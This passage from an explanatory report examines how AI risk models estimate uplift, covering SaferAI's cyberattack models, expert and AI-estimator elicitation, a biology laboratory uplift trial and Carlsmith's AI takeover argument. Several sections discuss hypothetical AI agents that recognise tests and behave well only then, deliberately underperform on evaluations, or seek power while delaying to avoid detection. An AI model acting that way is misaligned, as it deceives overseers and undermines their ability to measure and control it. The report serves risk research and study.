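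With steps that must all succeed, a more serious error comes from treating them as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers succeed at each one half the time on average. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. Now suppose that half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the other half succeed with probability 0.1. The average at each step is still 0.5, but the whole attack succeeds about ten times as often:

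(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) ÷ 2 = 0.295

The reason is that unskilled attackers drop out early, so the later steps mostly involve skilled ones.

| Step | Skilled share of the attackers who reach it | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 90% |

Multiplying the last column gives the correct 30 per cent.

Ignoring the shared cause can also lead an analyst to overestimate uplift while underestimating the overall risk. Suppose an AI system raises the unskilled attackers' chance of success at each of five steps from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises the average across all attackers from 0.5 to 0.7. An analyst who multiplies the averages will conclude that the chance of completing all five steps rises more than fivefold, from 3 to 17 per cent. The actual chance rises only from 29.5 to 31.1 per cent, because an attacker who succeeds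 half the time at each step still rarely completes all five.

When techniques are alternatives, a shared cause lowers the chance that at least one works. If two techniques each work half the time and are independent, an attacker who can try both has a 75 per cent chance of success. Murray and colleagues assume this independence in their OR gates. With the two kinds of attacker above, the chance is only 59 per cent, because people who fail with one technique tend to fail with the other.

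The AI system is a shared cause too, because its abilities at different steps tend to improve together. Murray and colleagues argue that they capture some of this dependence by asking for every estimate at a stated benchmark score. This works to the extent that the score reflects the system's ability at each step. But the score doesn't measure the attackers' skill or the victims' defences, which vary even when the AI system is the same.

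### Conditioning on only the previous step

Making each probability conditional on success at all the earlier steps accounts for dependence between them. Murray and colleagues start from this rule but ask experts to condition only on the step immediately before, because the whole attack fails if any step fails. That is true in their model, but it doesn't by itself justify the shortcut. Conditioning only on the previous step can give the wrong answer unless success at that step implies success at all the steps before it, or the earlier steps make no further difference.

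Some steps imply the earlier ones. For example, a gang cannot spread through a network it has not entered. But a gang can survey a network without administrator rights, which the ransomware model treats as necessary. An expert who knows only that the gang has surveyed the network may average over gangs with and without those rights. The model needs the probability for gangs that have them, which is probably higher.

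The example with two kinds of attacker illustrates the size of the error. If attackers could try every step whether or not they had succeeded at the earlier ones, the probability of success at each step after the first, given only success at the previous step, would be 0.82. Multiplying the probabilities for all five steps would give 0.5 × 0.82⁴, or about 23 per cent, instead of 30 per cent. Researchers could avoid the error by telling experts to assume that every earlier step has succeeded, which requires no additional estimates. Many experts may already picture the attack this way.

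Estimation is also difficult when attackers use the same tactic several times. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers every use. If a gang has to move between machines twice, it might succeed with probability 0.7 the first time and 0.95 the second, because it can reuse the method that worked. The probability that both moves succeed is then about 0.67, but an expert who treated them as independent and gave each a probability of 0.7 would answer 0.49.

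### The multiple-stage fallacy

Experts may understand all this and still give probabilities that are too low. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a tiny one. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for US president and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. On Silver's figures, his chance of passing the other two was 25 per cent, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent.

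Yudkowsky blamed a failure to condition each step properly on the earlier ones, which he thought was hard to avoid even for people who know the rule. Someone who only imagines Trump winning four stages revises their picture of the election less than someone who has watched it happen. He added that people overlook alternative ways to reach the outcome and avoid giving probabilities close to 100 per cent. If ten steps each have a 95 per cent chance of success, given success at the earlier ones, the overall probability is 60 per cent. Cautious experts who put each step at 85 per cent would get 20 per cent, so anyone who wants a low estimate has a reason to list more steps.

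One election is weak evidence of an error, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious version of the essay, says Silver's 2 per cent may have been reasonable in advance. The gap between 25 and 74 per cent is better evidence, because both figures are estimates for the same remaining stages.

Yudkowsky also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had used many steps to estimate whether cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that all his probabilities had been conditional and that he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He accepted that people find it hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, and that his first version was flawed because its entries for "other" problems added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure.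 But he defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict what share of website visitors will buy something, and he says it works much better than guessing the share directly. Another critic of Yudkowsky's essay recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had used the method all the time.

Splitting a pathway into steps is safer when the number of cases that pass each step can be counted, as a business can do with visitors to its website. Nobody can yet count how many gangs would pass each step with next year's AI, so the objection to splitting a pathway is stronger against AI risk models. Critics also raise it against Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover, which multiplies the probabilities of several premises.

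In SaferAI's ransomware model, multiplying the probabilities of nine uncertain steps gives a success rate of 6.4 per cent without AI. If each estimate were a tenth too low, the true rate would be about 15 per cent. The 6.4 per cent figure may be too low, since the researchers assumed elsewhere that about one attack in ten succeeds, though that assumption was also uncertain. If the success rates with and without AI were wrong by the same proportion, the error would cancel out of the uplift ratio. But if experts were reluctant to give high probabilities, the ratio would still be distorted, because this affects the estimates with AI more. If experts never went above 90 per cent for any of the nine steps, the estimated success rate could not exceed 39 per cent, however capable the AI system was.

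### Routes that nobody listed

A model can estimate one route correctly and still understate the total risk if it omits other routes. If three independent routes each have a 3 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 8.7 per cent, almost three times what a model of one route would give. If a shared cause made the routes tend to succeed together, the total would be lower, falling to 3 per cent if they always did.

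People are poor at noticing what a diagram leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of the reasons why a car might not start. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one with three main branches missing. The second group should have moved all the failures from the missing branches into "all other problems". Experienced mechanics moved only about half of them, and people without their experience did worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. A security expert who reviews a finished attack model is therefore likely to miss some gaps. Asking experts to list routes before they see the model would probably uncover more.

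SaferAI's models assign zero probability to success by unlisted routes, so they understate the risk both with and without AI. These two errors do not cancel if AI opens new routes. Suppose AI raises the success rate of the listed route from 3 to 4 per cent and makes two new routes possible, each with a 3 per cent chance of success. The model would show an uplift of one percentage point. The chance that at least one of the three routes works is 9.7 per cent, so the true uplift would be 6.7 points.

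### Asking for the total instead

After SaferAI presented its method, a critic in an online discussion guessed that experts would do better if they saw a full description of an AI system and estimated the yearly damage directly. SaferAI answered that experts had found narrow questions easier and had agreed more readily on the answers. It also referred to a textbook on expert judgement, which cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that detailed questions produce better estimates. SaferAI acknowledged that these old results might not apply to its own models.

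The critic did not accept that agreement about individual steps is an advantage. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts who estimate a total may each be picturing a different attack, and that narrow questions prevent this. It conceded that averaging estimates based on different attacks might be useful, but said it had not tested this.

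Agreement among experts on narrow questions is weak evidence of accuracy, particularly if they share a mistaken assumption. But direct estimates of total harm can also be far off, as when experts and superforecasters put the yearly damage from computer worms at ten or more times an estimate based on past worms. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the totals to find unrealistic parts of its models. So far it has lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts.

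The critic also argued that criminals will launch more attacks if attacks become more profitable, and that companies will spend more on defence if losses grow. In an invented example, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 4 per cent succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $8 million. AI doubles the success rate, which raises the loss to $16 million a year. The profits attract more criminals and attempts triple, which would bring the yearly loss to $48 million. Companies then tighten their security until only 3 per cent of attempts succeed, and the yearly rate falls to $18 million. A model with fixed factors can describe any one of these stages, but the loss over a whole year depends on how quickly each side reacts.

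Experts who estimate the total can account for such reactions, along with possibilities such as government intervention or software companies using AI to repair their own products. Nobody has shown that they do this well, and SaferAI doubted that they would. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent. SaferAI could link them with copulas, mathematical functions that make high values of one factor tend to occur with high values of another, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link.

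Jackson and colleagues describe two other options. One is to use an agent-based model, which simulates many attackers and defenders responding to one another, though analysts have to specify how each would respond. The other is to keep the model simple and revise it often as attacks and defences change. Participants in their workshop doubted that the field has enough people and money to keep up.

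## Whether test results can be turned into real-world probabilities

Even when an analyst divides a harm pathway into many small steps, the estimates for a new AI system have to come from indirect evidence, such as a benchmark score or the performance of volunteers in a laboratory. Someone then has to judge what that evidence implies about real attackers.

### Five experts and one benchmark

Before building its full models, SaferAI tried turning test results into real-world probabilities for a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group that had tricked its way into a large US company was to create and install working malware there. Professional forecasters had put the probability at 25 per cent without AI. For each of five hacking tasks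 from the Cybench benchmark, taken in order of difficulty, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with an AI system that could solve that task and nothing harder.

The experts met online for two hours, in two groups, and had about 15 minutes for each task. Five of them gave final answers for all five tasks:

| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI system can solve | Group A | Group B |
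|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Both groups had the same information. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system that could solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that the tasks were self-contained puzzles, whereas real malware has to cope with many connected problems at once. It also thought that using AI well is a rare skill. For the hardest task, Group B's answers are about 1.5 times the baseline and Group A's are almost 3 times. If the rest of the attack stayed the same, the estimated success of the whole attack would change by the same factors. The average of the five answers is 58 per cent, more than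 ten points from every expert's answer.

The five answers also provide less evidence than five independent opinions would, because the experts discussed each task within their group before answering a second time. On the fourth task, one member of Group A moved from 40 to 55 per cent after seeing that the others had answered 55 and 60. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a task's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network. The gap between the groups may partly reflect which argument came up first in each.

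Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks became steadily harder. Others asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI system could solve the task reliably or had done so only once. SaferAI's later models specify some of these details in advance, but the disagreement about what skill at puzzles implies remains. The pilot study concluded that building more puzzles of this kind would not help, and recommended tests that resemble the step itself.

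### Saturated scores and tests that do not fit

The best AI systems now solve essentially all of Cybench, so the pilot study's scale can no longer distinguish between them. An analyst can switch to a harder benchmark, but must then ask the experts again, because their answers were about particular Cybench tasks.

A benchmark can also measure the wrong thing, even if AI systems still have plenty of room to improve on it. For their nine cyberattack models, Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or money), so they used hacking benchmarks instead. The scenario with the largest estimated increase in harm, in which an amateur diverts invoice payments by email, consists mostly of social engineering. That estimate therefore depends more on the estimators' general beliefs about AI than on any test of the relevant skill.

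Tests of single tasks also don't measure whether a system can combine those tasks into a whole operation. A system might find a flaw in a website and write a program to exploit it, yet fail because it forgets which machines it has already entered. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, designed *CyScenarioBench* to address this. It argues that benchmarks of separate tasks need to be complemented by tests of whole operations, in which each decision affects the next.

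Using several benchmarks for each step would measure a model's abilities more fully, but each added benchmark multiplies the number of questions experts must answer. With five levels of ability on each of two benchmarks, they would have to consider 25 combinations instead of five. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests estimating a single underlying ability from all the scores, which SaferAI has not yet done.

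### When a test understates ability

Experts' errors about individual steps partly cancel out if some estimates are too high and others too low. But a benchmark score that understates what an AI system can do lowers all the estimates together, so these errors don't cancel out.

Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 40 per cent chance of success without AI (these figures are invented). Experts who knew the AI system's true ability would estimate a 60 per cent chance of success at each step with its help, but its test score leads them to estimate 50 per cent.

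| | Each step | Whole attack | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Estimate from the test score | 50% | 3.1% | 3.1 |
| Estimate from true ability | 60% | 7.8% | 7.6 |

The baseline does not depend on the test, so all of the error is in the uplift. If the low score also makes experts set both the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker 10 per cent too low, the estimated yearly harm will be about a third of what it should be. Recruiting more experts would not help, since they would all see the same score, and neither would adding more scenarios based on it.

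SaferAI's simulated ranges don't include this error, because every draw in a simulation uses the same score. An analyst could instead treat the score as uncertain, but would then have to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. In the example, a 20 per cent chance that the test understated the system's ability would raise the estimate for the whole attack from 3.1 to 4.1 per cent.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

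Uplift trials test people directly, so researchers don't have to infer what people could do from how well a model solves puzzles. The largest in a physical biology laboratory is the Active Site trial, whose results forecasters had tried to predict. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the techniques used. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying or had studied a biological science.

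All participants received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. They blocked AI tools for the first group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

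There were five tasks, and the main measure was the share of people who completed the three central ones: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
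| All three central tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The only statistically significant difference in success rates was in growing cells, among regular attenders. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four tasks after basic pipetting, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases.

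The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines evidence from all five tasks and gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps with a typical task. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure, which they had registered in advance.

The participants' behaviour may help explain why the effect was small. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and members of the AI group became less convinced during the trial that the models were helping them. For the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were correct about as often as the other group's. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Heavier users were not significantly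 more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using the models more may not have been enough.

### What the trial can supply to a risk model

The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real uplift. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

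An analyst should therefore use the whole interval. If the success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, ratios from 0.24 to 2.62 correspond to success rates with AI from 1.6 to 17 per cent. Righetti's bioterrorism model assumes that AI raises laboratory success among science graduates from 1 to 11 per cent, which is a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 11. Adding 10 points to 6.6 per cent gives a ratio of 2.5, which is just inside the interval, but a ratio of 11 is far outside it. Whether the trial contradicts Righetti's scenario depends on whether the effect of AI is better described as a difference or as a ratio, and one trial is not enough to determine which.

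The pooled result is easier to use because a lognormal curve centred near 1.4 closely matches its interval and could go directly into a Monte Carlo simulation. That curve gives about a 13 per cent chance that AI at least doubles success at a typical task. However, applying 1.42 to each of three steps and multiplying to get 2.9 would be a mistake, because the ratio estimated by the same statistical model for completing all three central tasks is 1.32.

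Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide beforehand how large an uplift would be worrying, and report that a system is below that level only if the data rule out an uplift that large. They give a ratio of 5 as an example. By that standard, the trial is reassuring about its main measure, because the upper end of the interval is 2.62. If the limit were 2, the same data would not rule out a worrying uplift.

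These figures apply to novices working alone for eight weeks. They are weak evidence about a trained biologist, who could recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or about a team with a year to spend. The trial also did not test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, so the trial does not give the probability that someone would complete a whole attack. The AI group's progress through the intermediate steps might matter more if people had unlimited time, since some of those who got further might eventually have finished.

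The trial's date also limits how its results can be used. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, because models, the software around them and people's skill at using them are all changing. The upper limit of 2.62 is therefore not a limit on what systems in late 2026 can do. An analyst could start from the trial's results and raise the estimate for newer systems, but the size of the increase would again be a matter of judgement.

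### Other trials, and predicting uplift from scores

Earlier trials mostly scored written work. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine evaluations of harmful tasks, five of which reported an uplift ratio. In one, 15 teams planned biological attacks, and the plans written with AI scored slightly worse than those written without it (a ratio of 0.94). In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, the ratio was 1.15. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 when people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the same model, among others, and found a much smaller effect in the laboratory. The tasks differed, which limits the comparison, but the gap is still a reason not to use a ratio from written plans as the uplift for a practical step.

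Cyber trials can go out of date even faster. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that both novices and technically skilled people struggled with the harder hacking exercises, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. According to RAND, people without cyber expertise can now solve all of those exercises by running an AI agent, a system that carries out the work itself instead of giving advice. A cyber risk model that used the 2025 result would now be badly wrong. The same improvement in AI may change less in a laboratory, where a person still has to handle the cells. RAND also cautions that such exercises leave out the help AI gives defenders.

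Since trials go out of date so quickly, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores:

U = β₁ × BM₁ + β₂ × BM₂ + … + βₙ × BMₙ

U is the uplift ratio, BM₁ to BMₙ are scores on n benchmarks, and each β is a weight that researchers would estimate from past trials. In an invented example with one benchmark and a constant added to the formula, models that score 30 and 50 produce ratios of 1.2 and 1.6. The ratio rises by 0.02 per point, so the predicted ratio for a model that scores 80 is 2.2. If the predicted ratio exceeded a set limit, the developer would run a new trial. Otherwise, it could rely on the prediction.

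Nobody has yet fitted the formula to real data, and the existing results are poorly suited to fitting it. The list contains only nine ratios, from trials with different tasks and scoring. Three of them (2.1, 1.5 and 1.32) are for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model's benchmark scores were presumably the same each time, so the formula would have predicted a single value for all three. The formula would also stop working once the benchmarks were saturated, and it cannot use the infinite ratio that results when nobody succeeds without AI.

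For ethical reasons, the trials have to use safe substitutes for dangerous tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks. In their example, the substitute must explain more than a quarter of the variation, so it could pass with almost three quarters unexplained. A risk model that used such a prediction would need a wide uncertainty range for that step.

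### Human experts and AI estimators

Benchmarks and trials don't directly provide most of the numbers, so people or AI systems have to estimate them. For SaferAI's small-company ransomware scenario, the nine human specialists made estimates, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts.

The human answers also had problems. One specialist gave an estimate of a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues checked whether people whose answers were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and was as low as 0.08 for one person.

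For probabilities, the AI estimates were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 per cent away. For quantities, such as the number of gangs or the cost of an attack, they were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If an AI system's estimates of two quantities are each 70 per cent below the human ones, its figure for expected harm is about one eleventh of the human figure. In parts of the comparison, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the AI system did.

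Part of this gap may come from an ambiguous question. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the exercise with panels of simulated experts run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both panels gave ransom figures below the baseline. The information sheet stated that 30 per cent of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, while the human answers were in line with the $550,000. When the question explicitly asked for the amount that paying victims give, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6 per cent of the human median. Because $165,000 is exactly 70 per cent below $550,000, the same misunderstanding might explain the largest gap in SaferAI's comparison, although SaferAI used a different AI model. Either figure can be correct if the risk model applies the 30 per cent exactly once.

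The AI estimators also expected less from systems that solve all of Cybench, on the grounds that it contains only puzzles, which was Group B's argument in the pilot study. But not all AI models give estimates like Group B's. When Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels the pilot study's questions, GPT-5.1's answers differed from Group A's by only 5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 4.1's were higher still.

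### How well researchers have tested the AI estimators

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* summarises four tests that Quarks and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI ran before the company used AI estimators widely. The estimator could tell harder Cybench tasks from easier ones by their descriptions. It generally predicted more uplift from systems that could solve harder tasks, and its estimates changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the attackers more skilled or the defences stronger. Its estimates were also close to those of one of the two human groups. In a separate check, its uplift estimates for the same AI systems differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points whether the researchers gave it the systems' Cybench or BountyBench results.

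These tests can detect an incoherent estimator but not one whose estimates are consistently too low. An estimator that halved every uplift would still rank the tasks correctly and react in the right direction to better defences. In the full ransomware model, the AI estimators were also sometimes incoherent, predicting less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task even though SaferAI had told them that the system could solve the easier ones too.

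Lorenz and Fritz tested estimates against known answers by hiding one AI system's result on a benchmark, showing the panel the results of other systems, and asking it to estimate the missing one. Across three hacking benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems' results. Most of this accuracy disappeared when the researchers withheld the names of the systems and benchmarks, so the panels had been using relevant knowledge. The panels' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, which makes them too narrow to use as confidence intervals.

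This is good evidence that AI systems can predict benchmark scores. A risk model also has to estimate an attacker's success from those scores, and the researchers had only human opinions to compare such estimates with.

The simulated panels are also less varied than their size suggests. In the first round, different expert roles played by the same AI model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same role played by different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's arguments, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five roles played by one model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and a panel drawn from several companies' models would better reflect the uncertainty.

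### AI systems as judges of risk from AI

SaferAI's study used Claude Sonnet 4.5's Cybench score to help define what attackers could do with the AI of late 2025, and also used the model to estimate how much harm such AI would cause. A bias in the model could therefore affect every estimate at once, just as an understated test score does. This bias could be unintentional, because an AI system learns mostly from text written before its release, which describes weaker systems, so it may underrate what its own generation can do. SaferAI's published instructions may have added to the bias, since they included a reminder that AI errors make an attack more likely to fail. A system that deliberately underperformed on tests would be a more serious problem, because it might also give low risk estimates, and the two errors would multiply.

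The AI estimators predicted less risk than the human experts, which is consistent with this concern. But the human experts may have overestimated the risk, as the forecasters did for the laboratory trial. SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to check all of the AI system's uplift estimates for implausible values, which should catch large errors but probably not a moderate bias in one direction. Comparing estimates from different companies' models could reveal a bias in only one of them, but not a bias they all share from training on the same outdated descriptions of AI.

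## Whether the method works for loss of control

Loss of control means harm that an AI system causes by acting against its operators' wishes. In the extreme case, AI systems would take power from people permanently. Jackson and colleagues trace the analysis of such catastrophes to a philosophical and technical literature separate from the engineering tradition of fault trees and event trees. The best-known argument in that literature still has the same form as an attack model, in which a chain of conditional probabilities is multiplied to give a total.

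### What changes when the AI system is the source of harm

The six-step method starts from the record of attackers without AI, such as ransomware gangs. But loss of control over AI cannot happen without AI, so the baseline is zero, the uplift is the whole risk, and the uplift ratio is infinite. The estimate also has no historical rate to start from.

The AI system also takes the place of the criminal, so the analyst has to estimate its tendencies as well as its abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gives an AI agent a million tasks a year. The agent tries to gain unauthorized access in one task in 100,000, and one attempt in five succeeds. The company can then expect ten attempts and two successes a year. Capability evaluations help estimate how often attempts succeed, but they provide little evidence about how often the agent makes them, which depends on what its training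 has disposed it to do.

Testers can look for such attempts directly, but rare ones are hard to find. If an agent makes no attempt in 1,000 test tasks, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. There could still be up to about 3,000 attempts in a million tasks.

More tests help only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, but makes a forbidden attempt in 1 per cent of other tasks. Testers will see a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate in use, however many tests they run. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this kind of danger with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up. An AI system with long-term goals might behave well until long after its release, because acting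 earlier would risk detection.

### Six premises multiplied together

Carlsmith wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power over people would allow them to do. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

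| Premise | Probability | Main reason for doubt | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Progress may be slower | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Narrower tools may do the same work | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem | 21% |
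| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may serve as warnings | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Society may respond in time | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He called the figures unstable. With low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the premises in the report.

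The first premise looks much more likely now than it did in 2021. Treating it as certain and leaving the other figures unchanged gives 7.9 per cent. However, the other figures should probably change too, because researchers have less time to learn how to make such systems safe if they arrive early.

### The dispute over the number of steps

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI takeover, thought 5 per cent was much too low. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the argument with three premises: the systems become feasible, safe ones are much harder to build, and the unsafe ones cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per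 cent.

Soares also made the multiple-stage objection described earlier, that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain put each step near 50 per cent. This gives 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two. Soares's own total fell to 69 per cent with all six premises, which he took as a sign that he had not fully avoided the error either.

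Soares proposed dividing survival, as well as catastrophe, into steps. Suppose humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent would put the chance of survival at 22.5 per cent, though Soares did not endorse these numbers. Cautious-sounding estimates can therefore produce a high or low risk, depending on which outcome the analyst divides into steps.

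In replies printed alongside the comments, Carlsmith said that some outcomes do require several things to happen, and that three premises are close to the minimum for this one. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. If humanity had even a 30 per cent chance of surviving without all three, its total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46 per cent, which is about twice the original 22.5 per cent.

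The number of steps explains little of the gap between 5 and 77 per cent. Soares's estimate changes by only eight points between the two versions, and Carlsmith's hardly changes, though he deliberately kept his consistent. They disagree much more about how the world would respond to danger. Soares expects few warnings, because he thinks an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warnings it gets, as he thinks it did after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith pointed to the strong public reaction to the accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But he was considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because a world that suffers the first trillion dollars of damage may be likely to suffer worse. Raising that figure from 40 to 80 per cent would double his total to about 10 per cent.

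In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated the same premises. The table shows their median for each one.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems feasible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Permanent loss of power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
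| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less confident about the last three. The sixth premise is partly a moral question, so a good forecasting record is less relevant to it. The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1 per cent, five times the product in the table. Such a gap can arise even if each forecaster is consistent, because the median answers to different premises may come from different people.

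### From single numbers to distributions

Other researchers built the six premises into an interactive program. Users set each probability with a slider, compare their overall estimate with those of the report's reviewers (whose median was about 9 per cent), and decide how much weight to give broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. People who discussed the program at a workshop found problems with some premises. AI systems that took over quietly, through persuasion and economic pressure, might never visibly cause the trillion dollars of damage that one premise requires. The third premise also leaves open whether safe AI systems exist alongside the unsafe ones and could help to defend against them, so anyone estimating the probabilities of the later premises has to average over very different scenarios.

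In 2022 a health economist used the same structure to argue that much of the apparent risk disappears once analysts account for uncertainty. The economist asked 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk to estimate the probability of each step towards a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, assuming someone builds AI with general human-level ability. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

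| Summary of the survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Combine the answers to each step first, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Ordinary average of the 5,000 products | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the 5,000 products | 1.6% |
| Share of products below 3% | About half |
| Share of products above 35% | 7.6% |

To find the geometric mean of the odds for n probabilities, an analyst converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability. The 1.6 per cent is a close approximation, because the economist's computer could not take the 5,000th root. A few very low products pull this figure down a long way, and removing the most extreme answers to each question raised it to about 7 per cent.

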